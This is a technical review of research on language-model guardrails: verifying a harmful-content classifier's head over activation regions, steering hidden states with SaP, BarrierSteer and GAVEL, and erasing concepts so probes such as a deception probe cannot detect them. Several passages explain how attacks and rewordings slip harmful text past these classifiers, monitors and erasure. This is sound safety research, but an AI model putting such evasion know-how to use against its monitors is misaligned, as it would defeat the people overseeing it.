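A guardrail classifier screens the text passing between a user and a language model and flags text it classifies as harmful. Developers usually test one by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful text past it. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempt a proof instead. They collect the activations that known harmful exchanges produce, enclose them in a region that serves as the definition of "harmful", and check whether the classifier flags every point inside.

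They trained three classifiers, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. The training data were labelled exchanges between people and language models, from the collection of 34,248 that Ghosh and Varshney (2025) describe in *Aegis2.0*. In each classifier, the lower layers turn an exchange into a vector h at a single token position, the first for BERT and the last for the other two. The head then computes a score σ(w·h + b), where the sigmoid σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The classifier flags the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

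The harmful examples come from a different dataset, *ToxiGen*, which Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built by having GPT-3 write statements about 13 minority groups. Almost none of these statements contain slurs or swearwords, which makes the toxic ones hard to detect. Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 harmful exchanges and 100 benign ones.

### Rotated boxes and their worst corner

The simplest region is a box around all the harmful activations. If activations rise and fall together, a box with sides along the original coordinates contains a lot of empty space. Kezins and colleagues therefore rotate the box, using a method from *ANTONIO* (2023), a tool for building verification benchmarks from text. They use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the activations vary most, then align the sides of the box with those directions.

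Suppose three exchanges have the activations (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the head computes h₁ − h₂ + 1 before the sigmoid, which gives 1 for all three. The ordinary box also contains (0, 2), where the result is −1. The rotated box is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), where the result is always 1. Rotating the weights w in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the rotation adds no error.

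Another approach uses several smaller boxes. The HDBSCAN algorithm groups activations that point in similar directions, without needing the number of groups in advance, and each group gets its own rotated box. HDBSCAN can also leave isolated points ungrouped.

Each box can be verified by checking a single point. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so the score is lowest at the corner where w·h + b is smallest. The box formula for linear scores gives this minimum exactly. If the classifier flags this corner, it flags the whole box; otherwise, the corner is a counterexample. The calculation takes one pass through the coordinates, so it is fast even for Llama.

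### Counterexamples for all three classifiers

Kezins and colleagues chose two thresholds using 100 harmful and 100 benign exchanges. The "optimal" threshold best balances catching harmful exchanges with passing benign ones. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful exchanges, so the classifier misses none of them.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
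| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful exchanges | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The verification found a counterexample for every classifier at both thresholds, using either the single box or the clustered boxes. The paper gives one verdict for each set of clustered boxes, so some individual boxes may have passed. Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the classifiers offers a strict guarantee over harmful content and that red-teaming can't replace verification.

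They then ran the classifiers on the exchanges they had used to build the regions, which gave the low scores in the last row. In one missed exchange, the user lists insulting generalisations about women and the response is a stray remark about articles from Philadelphia. They take such cases as confirmation that the counterexamples reflect real failures and aren't merely a result of oversized boxes.

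It is debatable whether every such exchange is harmful. GPT-3 wrote ToxiGen's statements by continuing prompts, and each statement is labeled according to its prompt. When Hartvigsen and colleagues had people rate a sample, the raters judged only 67.7% of the ordinary statements generated from toxic prompts to be toxic. Some exchanges may therefore pair a hateful prompt with a harmless continuation, as in the example about women. A classifier should flag these exchanges if it screens users' messages, but not if it screens only responses.

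### What the proof adds to running the classifier

The missed exchanges also make the proof largely unnecessary. The single box contains the activations of all 10,000 exchanges, including the one that BERT scored at 0.070, so it was certain to fail at a threshold of 0.13 or 0.48. The same is true of the other two classifiers. Anyone building the box already has the activations, and one more multiplication by w gives the scores. (For the clustered boxes, failure is certain only if a missed exchange belongs to one of the clusters.)

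A tighter region would not help either. The score w·h + b changes at a constant rate along the line between any two activation vectors, so no point on that line scores lower than both ends. The lowest score over the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the harmful activations, is therefore the lowest score of any exchange used to build it. For this head, verifying the hull is the same as running the classifier on the 10,000 exchanges, and verifying a box that contains the hull adds only a check of the space outside it.

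If a box passed, the extra space would matter because the proof would cover activations that nobody had tested. But a box this large is likely to fail even for a classifier that catches every known example because, as with the boxes for CLIP, its worst corner combines extremes that no single exchange is likely to have. The lowest of 10,000 normally distributed values is typically about 3.8 standard deviations below the average. For GPT-2's usual 768 coordinates, the same rough calculation puts the corner 3.8 × √768, or about 105, standard deviations below the average of w·h + b.

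Another problem with the region for GPT-2 is that it appears to include many benign exchanges. A box built from 9,900 harmful exchanges captured 83 of the 100 held out, with a precision of 56%. On the usual definition of precision, the box also contained about 65 of the 100 benign exchanges. At its optimal threshold, GPT-2 correctly leaves 75 benign exchanges unflagged, so at least 40 of these must lie inside the "harmful" box, where the verification counts each correct decision as a safety hole.

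A more informative result would be the largest box that passes, together with the share of new harmful exchanges that fall inside it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, report both kinds of figure for the small sentence classifiers behind the safeNLP benchmark, using 3,400 chatbot questions and 989 medical queries. Verification always failed for one large box around all the sentences of a dataset, shrunk to exclude sentences of the other class. It did much better for tiny cubes around each sentence, but few rewordings of the sentences fell inside them:

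| Region | Proved, chatbot questions | Rewordings inside | Proved, medical queries | Rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |

In the last row, only 10 of 11,209 reworded medical queries lie in any of the cubes. Boxes around a sentence and its rewordings gave a better balance, partly because of their size and partly because their shape fits the rewordings.

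### Why Llama's box captures so few new exchanges

The single box for Llama captured only 23% of the held-out harmful exchanges, although Llama is the most accurate of the three classifiers. Clustered boxes raised that share to at most 28%, while precision fell from 89% to about 64%. Kezins and colleagues infer that Llama spreads its representations of harm over a vast region, and suggest that this may be why it classifies so well.

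The number of coordinates could explain much of the result without any such spread. Take one coordinate and 9,900 recorded values. A new value from the same source is equally likely to take any of 9,901 ranks, so it falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/9,901. The box misses an exchange if even one coordinate is out of range. If the coordinates are independent, a new exchange falls inside the box with probability

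(1 − 2/9,901)^d,

where d is the number of coordinates. This is about 86% for the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 and 44% for the 4,096 of Llama, against observed rates of 83% and 23%. The formula doesn't involve how widely the activations spread, because the box stretches with them.

Tighter convex regions would capture even fewer new samples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones.

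### Coverage under a Gaussian mixture

Since no box passed, Kezins and colleagues also tried a description of harm that allows partial success. They used a Gaussian mixture, which models the harmful activations as a combination of K bell-shaped distributions called components. Component c has a weight π_c, a mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. If h follows component c, then w·h + b follows a normal distribution with mean w·μ_c + b and variance wᵀΣ_c w. The score exceeds τ exactly when w·h + b exceeds ln(τ/(1 − τ)), so this normal distribution gives the probability of a flag for that component. The coverage is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by π_c.

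| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful test exchanges flagged, optimal threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Coverage, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Coverage, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Accuracy, optimal threshold | 90% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Accuracy, pessimistic threshold | 70.5% | 58.5% | 98.5% |

Coverage is the probability that the classifier flags a vector drawn from the fitted mixture. Real activations would have to follow that mixture for coverage to equal the share of harmful exchanges the classifier flags, and the first two rows suggest they don't.

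For BERT, the mixture has a single cloud, which reproduces the average and spread of w·h + b over the 10,000 exchanges but assumes that the values form a bell curve. Under that assumption, a coverage of 55% means that the average is only 0.13 standard deviations above the threshold. If BERT catches 86% of the 10,000 exchanges, the distribution must be lopsided, with most values slightly above the threshold and the rest well below it. If it doesn't, the 100 test exchanges are not typical. Counting how many of the 10,000 exchanges BERT flags would settle this without a mixture, but the paper doesn't report this count.

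BERT reaches 100% coverage only when the threshold falls to 0.13, where it also flags 59 of the 100 benign exchanges. A classifier that flagged everything would also have 100% coverage. Even at 0.13, BERT misses the known harmful exchange that it scored at 0.070, so 100% coverage does not guarantee that it will catch all harmful exchanges in real text. The miss is consistent with the reported coverage, which is a probability rounded to two decimals and therefore allows up to 50 misses in 10,000.

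For Llama, 80% is probably too low. If Llama missed 20% of such exchanges at its threshold, the chance that all 100 randomly chosen test exchanges would reach it would be about two in ten billion. The mixture is probably the cause. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has over eight million separate entries, too many to estimate from 10,000 exchanges, so Kezins and colleagues kept only the variance of each activation within a cloud. This ignores how activations vary together. If h₁ and h₂ each have variance 1 and always rise and fall together, h₁ − h₂ never changes, but the simplified model gives it a variance of 2. The model also gives h₁ + h₂ a variance of 2, although its true variance is 4.

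Kezins and colleagues attribute the differences in coverage to how stably the three models represent harm. But GPT-2, which has the highest coverage at the optimal threshold, is the worst classifier on the ordinary test. The mixtures also differ between models. GPT-2's has three clouds with full covariance, Llama's has three with variances only, and BERT's has one with full covariance, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in coverage comes from the classifiers and how much from the mixtures.

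### Activation vectors that no text produces

Most vectors in these regions, like most in the safeNLP boxes, do not correspond to any text. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) give a counting argument in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible prompts, which produce finitely many activation vectors. Everything else in the space is a "hole". They prove that steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, almost surely moves the activations into a hole. The worst corner of a box combines extreme values from many exchanges, and very probably lies in a hole too.

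The counterexample still matters because scores change gradually. If the corner scores well below the threshold, so do all the vectors near it, and one prompt that lands among them is enough to get past the classifier. We can't rule out such a prompt by counting the possible texts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^2,407 texts of 512 tokens, the longest that Kezins and colleagues used in training it. Dividing the range of each of its 768 coordinates into ten gives 10^768 cells, so there are more than enough texts to reach every cell, though nothing shows that they do. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

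Kezins and colleagues say it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn a counterexample back into text, because one vector compresses the whole exchange. For GPT-2 and Llama, compression is probably not the obstacle. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in models of this type, which read text from left to right, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. A vector that comes from a prompt therefore identifies it. (The theorem doesn't cover BERT, which reads in both directions.)

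If the activations at every position are available, one can find the prompt by trying each token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the first vector, fixing that token, and moving on to the next position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different position-by-position search to recover 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. But a counterexample to the guardrail property is a single vector at a single position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work, and if the vector lies in a hole, no prompt produces it. The remaining option is red-teaming, which here means searching for text whose activations fall in the failing part of the box.

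### Harmful text whose activations fall outside the region

The proof covers only the head, a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that it proves nothing about the lower layers, which determine where in activation space a text ends up. Even if a box had passed, an attacker could reword a harmful request until its activations fell outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply. Other categories of harm may also fall outside. The regions come only from toxic statements about minority groups, so they offer no assurance about requests for help with weapons or self-harm.

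Cheng and colleagues added a monitor that raises a warning when an activation falls outside their region. That worked for Audi's steering network because the region represented normal driving, so an activation outside it was a reason for caution. Here the region represents harmful text, and benign text is supposed to fall outside it. The same monitor would therefore flag most harmless messages, and it couldn't distinguish them from a harmful request that the lower layers had wrongly mapped outside the region.

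## Keeping a language model's hidden states inside learned limits

A verifier checks whether a network already has a property, whereas enforcement changes the activations while the network runs so that they meet the specification. Whenever the hidden state at some layer violates a limit, a program moves it back within the limit before later layers use it. If the move always succeeds, the limit holds at that layer for every prompt, without the kind of proof over a region that Kezins and colleagues attempted for harmful activations. Enforcement also suits language models because they are too large to verify from tokens to output. However, the text may not change along with the hidden state.

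### Projection onto linear limits

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces SaP (Safety Polytope). A small encoder turns the hidden state h into 16,384 features, E(h) = max(0, Wh + c). SaP imposes a few dozen limits of the form φ_k·E(h) ≤ ξ_k on these features, and a state counts as safe if it satisfies all of them. SaP learns both the encoder and the limits from responses labelled safe or unsafe. The limits are linear in the features but not in h, because the encoder replaces negative values with zero. On Ministral-8B, attacks meant to elicit harmful responses succeeded 1.7% of the time with the encoder and 51.5% of the time with linear limits placed directly on h.

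While the model writes, SaP looks for the nearest state that satisfies the limits. At each token where h violates one, it tries to

minimise ‖h′ − h‖₁ subject to φ_k·E(h′) ≤ ξ_k for every k,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates. The later layers continue from h′. In practice, SaP takes 100 gradient steps on a combination of this distance and a penalty for violations, so h′ may still violate a limit. Even the specification over activations therefore holds only approximately.

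Chen and colleagues also steered with an ordinary neural classifier trained on the same hidden states. The table compares the two approaches, with attack success averaged over nine attack methods.

| | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy, SaP | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Classification accuracy, ordinary classifier | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| Successful attacks, no steering | 12.9% | 55.8% | 27.6% |
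| Successful attacks, SaP | 0.3% | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Successful attacks, ordinary classifier | 5.1% | 40.5% | 16.4% |

SaP changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by at most 0.1 points. Its average attack success rate for Qwen2 comes almost entirely from one attack method that still succeeded every time; the other eight averaged 0.8%. On Ministral, Chen and colleagues noticed that the steered model often responded to attacks with incoherent text, which is harmless but not a good answer.

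The ordinary classifier was more accurate on all three models but steered worse, so accuracy on labelled states is a poor guide to how well a classifier works as a limit. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) used features from a sparse autoencoder and found that two linear limits worked best for 12 of the 13 categories of harm with results on Qwen3.5-9B, at accuracies of 95% to 99%. They tested only classification, so two limits may not be enough for steering.

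### Barriers learned from labelled responses

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces SaP's limits with more flexible ones and SaP's gradient steps with a formula. In its method, BarrierSteer, each limit is a barrier function b_k, a five-layer neural network that turns a hidden state h into one number. The state satisfies the limit if b_k(h) ≥ 0. The main experiments use four barriers.

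The training data start with model responses to prompts for 320 harmful behaviours. A separate language model labels each response as safe or unsafe, and every token's hidden state at layer 20 inherits the label. This gives about 2.75 million labelled states per model. It also means that the polite opening words of a harmful response count as unsafe. Training minimises

Σ_safe Σ_k max(0, −b_k(h)) + λ Σ_unsafe max(0, min_k b_k(h) + ε).

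The first part is zero when every barrier is at least zero on every safe state. The second is zero when, on every unsafe state, at least one barrier is −ε or lower.

### The control-barrier condition

Barrier functions come from control theory, where engineers use them to keep robots and vehicles out of dangerous states. Let b be a vehicle's distance from a wall. The control-barrier condition is

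db/dt ≥ −αb.

With α = 0.5 per second, a vehicle 10 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 5 metres per second, a vehicle 2 metres away may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and a vehicle at the wall may not move any closer. The distance therefore never becomes negative. If b starts negative, the condition forces it to rise, so the violation shrinks.

Tran and colleagues treat the hidden states at successive tokens as positions of a moving object. Let v = h_t − h_{t−1} be the movement from the previous token's state to the current one. If any barrier is negative at h_t, BarrierSteer looks for the movement u closest to v that meets the condition:

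minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇b_k(h_t)·u + αb_k(h_t) ≥ 0 for every k.

The gradient ∇b_k points in the direction in which b_k rises fastest, so ∇b_k·u estimates how much the movement u changes b_k. The state h_{t−1} + u then replaces h_t, and the model continues from there. A larger α requires a stronger correction.

With a single barrier B, no search is necessary. If v already meets the condition, u = v. Otherwise the closest solution adds just enough of the gradient to meet it exactly:

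u = v + λ∇B(h_t), with λ = −(∇B(h_t)·v + αB(h_t)) / ‖∇B(h_t)‖².

Suppose that h is a single number, B(h) = h and α = 0.1. If the state moves from −1 to −1.2, then v = −0.2, but the condition requires u ≥ 0.12. The corrected state is −1 + 0.12 = −0.88, which is better than −1.2 but still unsafe. If the state instead moves from −2 to −1, then v = 1 meets the condition, so BarrierSteer leaves the state at −1, which is also unsafe.

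### Merging several limits into one

To use the single-barrier formula, BarrierSteer merges its barriers into

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ_k exp(−κb_k(h)).

The merged barrier B(h) is smooth and never exceeds the smallest individual barrier, so B(h) ≥ 0 implies that all the limits hold. For two barriers with values 0.1 and 0.5 and κ = 10, B is about 0.098. B can be lower than the smallest barrier by up to ln(K)/κ, where K is the number of barriers. The main experiments use four barriers and κ = 100, so the difference is at most 0.014.

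In a separate experiment on Qwen2, Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 categories of harm, including fraud and hate speech. Without steering, 22.8% of responses were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.86%. They see this as evidence that separately trained barriers can be combined.

I doubt that combination explains most of the improvement. The 0.86% harmful rate comes from κ = 0.01, where the merged barrier can reach zero only if the 14 barriers average at least ln(14)/0.01, or about 264. Training with the loss above doesn't push barriers to such values, so the merged barrier is far below zero even when the individual violations are slight, and the formula produces a huge correction. With κ = 50, which keeps B close to the smallest barrier, the harmful rate was 7.6%, worse than the average single barrier. The paper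 gives no ability scores for this experiment. In a test on Gemma-2-9B with α = 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced the MMLU score from 71.0% to 44.3%, so the low harmful rate on Qwen2 may have come with a large loss of ability.

### Results on four model families

The main experiments use 80 harmful behaviours that were not used in training. In the table, "standard attacks" is the average over nine methods, and "adaptive attack" is another attack that adjusts to the defended model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

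| | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, standard attacks, no steering | 19.5% | 51.2% | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| The same with SaP | 8.0% | 23.9% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| The same with BarrierSteer | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmful responses, adaptive attack, no steering | 70.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| The same with BarrierSteer | 53.0% | 19.6% | 1.6% | 24.8% |
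| MMLU, without and with BarrierSteer | 71.9%, 71.9% | 64.7%, 63.1% | 46.5%, 46.6% | 55.7%, 55.7% |
| GSM8K, without and with BarrierSteer | 74.2%, 73.7% | 64.2%, 62.6% | 20.9%, 20.9% | 24.9%, 13.0% |

BarrierSteer nearly eliminates harmful responses to the standard attacks, but Gemma still responds harmfully more than half the time under the adaptive attack. The models mostly keep their general ability, except that Qwen2's mathematics score falls by almost half, as it does with SaP. SaP also does much worse on Ministral in these tests than in its own paper. Tran and colleagues attribute such differences to their stricter test, since some earlier tests included behaviours from the training data.

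The strength α needs careful tuning. The paper's text gives α = 0.01 for these results, but its full list of settings shows that the figures for every model except Qwen2 come from α = 0.1. For Ministral, α = 0.01 would leave 8.6% of responses harmful. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce the GSM8K score from 62.6% to 10.3% and increase refusals of harmless requests from 21% to 68%.

The language model that labelled the training responses also judged the test responses. If it overlooks some kind of harm, the barriers never learn about that harm and the test doesn't count it.

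The formula makes BarrierSteer fast. On Qwen2, it adds 2.4 milliseconds to each token that needs steering, while SaP adds 191, or 79 times as much. The ratio is smaller for complete responses. One set of prompts took 35.3 seconds without steering, 39.4 with BarrierSteer and 102.1 with SaP.

### Exact statements and local assumptions

Two parts of the guarantee are exact. If the merged barrier is at least zero, every individual barrier is too. The movement u also satisfies the inequality at h_t if the gradient there isn't zero.

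Under the paper's theorem, a safe state stays safe after the movement, and a violation shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size at each step. For α = 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only about 1% per step, far too little to explain the results in the table. The theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth, which is true by design, and that hidden states evolve smoothly enough for a straight-line estimate to be accurate over one step. The second assumption is doubtful because a transformer computes each hidden state from the text so far, not by adjusting the previous state, and the states at neighbouring tokens can be far apart. Tran and colleagues defend the estimate on the grounds that it covers only one step at a time and that similar estimates have worked in other generative models, including diffusion models, which produce their output by gradually removing noise.

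The theorem also evaluates the barrier and its gradient at the point where the movement starts, whereas BarrierSteer evaluates them at h_t but starts the movement from h_{t−1}. In the example where the state moved from −2 to −1, the correction leaves the violation at h_t unchanged at 1.

Tran and colleagues say they offer no worst-case guarantee, since a corrected state may still lie outside the safe set and later layers can produce unsafe text from a state inside it. They describe their guarantees as "conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property". This condition is a more demanding form of the concept link, because the barrier must also be accurate for states that the steering creates.

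### How a state can become "safe" without a change in meaning

A barrier can classify every known state correctly and still fail when used for steering. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and the model writes harmful text whenever h₁ > 1. In all the training data, h₂ happens to equal h₁. The barrier b(h) = 4 − h₁ − 3h₂ then makes no mistakes on that data, because it equals 4 − 4h₁, which is negative exactly when h₁ > 1.

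The state (2, 2) is harmful, with b = −4. The shortest move that raises b to zero ends at (1.6, 0.8). This new state counts as safe under the barrier, but h₁ is still above 1 and the text is still harmful. Most of the movement was in h₂, which strongly affects the barrier but has no effect on the text. The problem could not show up in the training data because they contain no states where h₁ and h₂ differ. Something similar may explain why the more accurate classifiers steered worse than SaP.

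SaP's results on Ministral suggest that steering can change how the limits classify hidden states without changing the model's answer. For comparison, Chen and colleagues made the model output "Sorry" whenever SaP's limits classified a token as unsafe. Its MMLU score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to guessing, so the limits must have misclassified many harmless questions. With steering instead of "Sorry", the score was 63.3%. SaP presumably applied steering on the same questions, with almost no effect on the answers. This is desirable when the question is harmless, but steering could also fail to change the answer to a harmful question.

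To tell whether a correction worked, one has to let the model finish its response and judge the text for coherence as well as harm. Checking the barrier's value again can't settle this, because the correction was meant to raise that value. A second classifier trained on ordinary hidden states might also be wrong about steered ones.

Tests of this kind give some support to BarrierSteer. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the barriers only to decide when to intervene, and then applied a fixed change to the hidden state. The harmful rate was 18.2% with one fixed change, 12.5% with another, and 0.0% with the barriers' own gradients. The gradients therefore seem to point towards something that affects the text. It is less clear that this is the named concept, because in the experiment with 14 categories, the barrier trained only on copyright violations reduced the harmful rate across all categories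 from 22.8% to 5.7%.

### Rules over detected elements

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) splits broad ideas such as "unsafe" into 23 narrower ones called cognitive elements, including "threaten", "taxation" and "create content". A small recurrent network reads activations from the middle and later layers and estimates the probability of each element as the monitored model writes. To train this network, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write example sentences for each element. They then told the monitored model to think about the element while revising each sentence, and recorded its activations.

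Specifications are logical formulas over these elements. The rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority is

threaten AND taxation,

and the rule for phishing is

create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information).

In most of the experiments, an element counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation. When a rule is true, the program can stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or steer the activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues evaluated only GAVEL's detection, so their results don't show how well these interventions work.

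The tests of GAVEL covered nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, using conversations written by GPT-4.1. GAVEL's average area under the ROC curve was 0.99, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless conversations) was 96%, with almost no false alarms. A classifier trained on activations from whole categories of misuse reached 92% balanced accuracy, with false alarms on 7% of harmless conversations. GAVEL added less than 1% to generation time. In four categories tested in Spanish and Mandarin, it detected 86% to 98% of the misuse, although the training sentences were in English.

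False alarms may be more common than in the main results. Another comparison in the paper gives rates of 14% for online-shopping scams and 9% for racism, where the main table has zero. The rate was 8.8% on ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset. False alarms are more likely in long conversations, because an element needs to appear only once. If each short stretch of harmless text had a 0.1% chance of triggering an element, and the stretches were independent, the chance of triggering it at least once in 1,000 stretches would be 63%.

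Some false alarms would remain even if the network detected every element perfectly, because a company's genuine newsletter that asks readers to click a link satisfies the rule for phishing. GAVEL therefore depends both on how well the activations reveal the elements and on how well the rule describes the misuse. People can check the rule by reading it, and can change it without retraining the network. A barrier trained on responses labelled "unsafe" has no such rule to read. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could obtain the harmful behaviour without triggering the elements in the rule.

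## What a bound on a linear probe proves about a concept's absence

SaP and BarrierSteer try to keep a learned score within a limit while a language model runs. A verifier can sometimes prove in advance that such a score will stay within its limit, for example that a linear probe's deception score stays below a threshold for every input in a region. Even then, the activations may represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect.

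### Five claims and what a proof can reach

| Claim | What one can prove |
|---|---|
| This probe stays below its threshold on a region | The whole claim, with a verifier |
| No linear probe can detect the concept | The claim for a given dataset, by comparing averages |
| No probe of a stated richer class can detect it | The claim for a given dataset, if the class is linear in a fixed list of features |
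| The activations carry no information about it | The claim only if one knows how inputs and concept are distributed |
| The model does not use it | That the output ignores a given direction, but not that it ignores the concept |

A bound on one probe's output applies to each point of a region separately, whereas claims about what probes can detect concern whether, in a population of inputs with and without the concept, anyone could tell the two groups apart from their activations. An uninformative probe can still exceed its threshold, so a proof that no linear probe is informative doesn't imply that a particular probe stays below its threshold.

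Each claim in the table is stronger than the one above it, except the last. If the activations carry no information about a concept, nothing the later layers compute from them can depend on it, so the model cannot use it. The converse is false, because the activations can carry information that the model doesn't use.

It is usually false that an unmodified language model's activations contain no information about a concept. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the last token's vector almost surely identifies the prompt, so if the prompt determines whether the concept is present, the vector does too, in principle. The practical question is how complicated a probe has to be to extract the answer.

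### The LEACE theorem

Concept erasure means editing activations so that classifiers can no longer predict a concept from them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found an exact condition for linear classifiers. Let h be the activations and let z be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. A convex loss, such as the log loss used in logistic regression, measures the errors of a linear predictor w·h + b. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess exactly when

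E[h | z = 1] = E[h | z = 0].

In words, the average activation vector must be the same with and without the concept, which is equivalent to zero covariance between z and every activation. The theorem also covers concepts with more than two values, where all the averages must agree. Activations that satisfy the condition "linearly guard" the concept.

The first half of the proof relies on the loss being convex, which means that replacing every activation vector with the average for its concept value can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the averages are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every input, so the original predictor can't have beaten a constant guess. For the other half, we start from the best constant guess p, the share of inputs that contain the concept. At that point, the gradient of the expected log loss with respect to w is E[(p − z)h] = −Cov(h,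 z). If this covariance isn't zero, moving w a small step along it lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

Anyone can therefore check the condition on a dataset by computing two averages, without training a probe. If the averages differ, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes them equal. Write c for Cov(h, z), μ for the overall average and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the erasing map is

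r(h) = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

with a pseudoinverse if Σ has no inverse. Among all affine maps that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

To see why the map involves Σ, let s be +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, let e be an independent coin flip with values ±1, and let h = (s + e, e). The average of h is (1, 0) when the concept is present and (−1, 0) when it is absent. Deleting the direction that separates these averages leaves (0, e), which also destroys the copy of e in the first activation. LEACE instead subtracts h₁ − h₂ = s from the first activation and leaves (e, e). Both edits remove the concept, but the mean squared change is 2 for deletion and 1 for LEACE.

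### What happens to a model after erasure

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasure also narrowed the gap in the profession classifier's success rate between men and women in the same profession, from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised the gap again to 0.158. Erasure equalises men's and women's average activations over all professions together, so a difference can remain within each profession.

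In their second experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of a language model. Editing one layer changes the activations in the next, so they fitted the maps in order from the first layer to the last. For LLaMA-30B, the prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, but erasing random directions left it at 0.62. They take this as strong evidence that language models rely on linearly encoded parts of speech.

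The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Erasure raised Pythia-12B's loss to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its overall frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should beat that baseline, so the erasure probably damaged something else too. SAL, an older method, raised the loss to 4.69 and would have made the model's reliance on parts of speech look even greater.

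### A concept that no linear predictor finds

Let h = (a, b), where a and b are each +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally likely. The concept is the product a·b, so it is present when a and b agree. The points with the concept, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the points without it, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The LEACE condition holds, and the erasing map leaves the activations unchanged.

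Logistic regression on these points gives w = 0. With a threshold slightly above the resulting constant score, a verifier could prove that this probe never fires anywhere in activation space. But two ReLU units recover the concept perfectly:

max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) = |a + b|,

which is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. Many networks have units like these in the very next layer.

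No linear probe beats chance on log loss here, but some do on accuracy, although people often say that every linear probe is at chance. The rule "present if a + b > 1" classifies three of the four points correctly. Its one error, at (−1, −1), is far on the wrong side of the boundary, which adds a large penalty to the log loss. With the score a + b − 1, the average log loss is 0.997, compared with 0.693 for a constant guess.

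Loss and accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose a single activation equals 1 for 99% of the inputs with the concept and −99 for the other 1%, and these values are negated for inputs without the concept. Both averages are zero, so the theorem applies, yet a threshold at zero classifies 99% of inputs correctly. Specifications over activations usually involve thresholds, so equal averages alone don't rule out an accurate probe of the kind a verifier would analyse.

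### Subsets and new data

Averages that are equal over a whole population can differ over part of it, such as a verification region. For example, among the points with b = 1, the concept equals a, and a linear probe detects it perfectly.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) found this problem in chest X-rays in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. A hospital might share a network's activations for diagnosing a collapsed lung but want to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After they used LEACE to erase information about the tube from the activations, a linear classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.606. Their strongest attack, which could use a small nonlinear network, reached 0.771.

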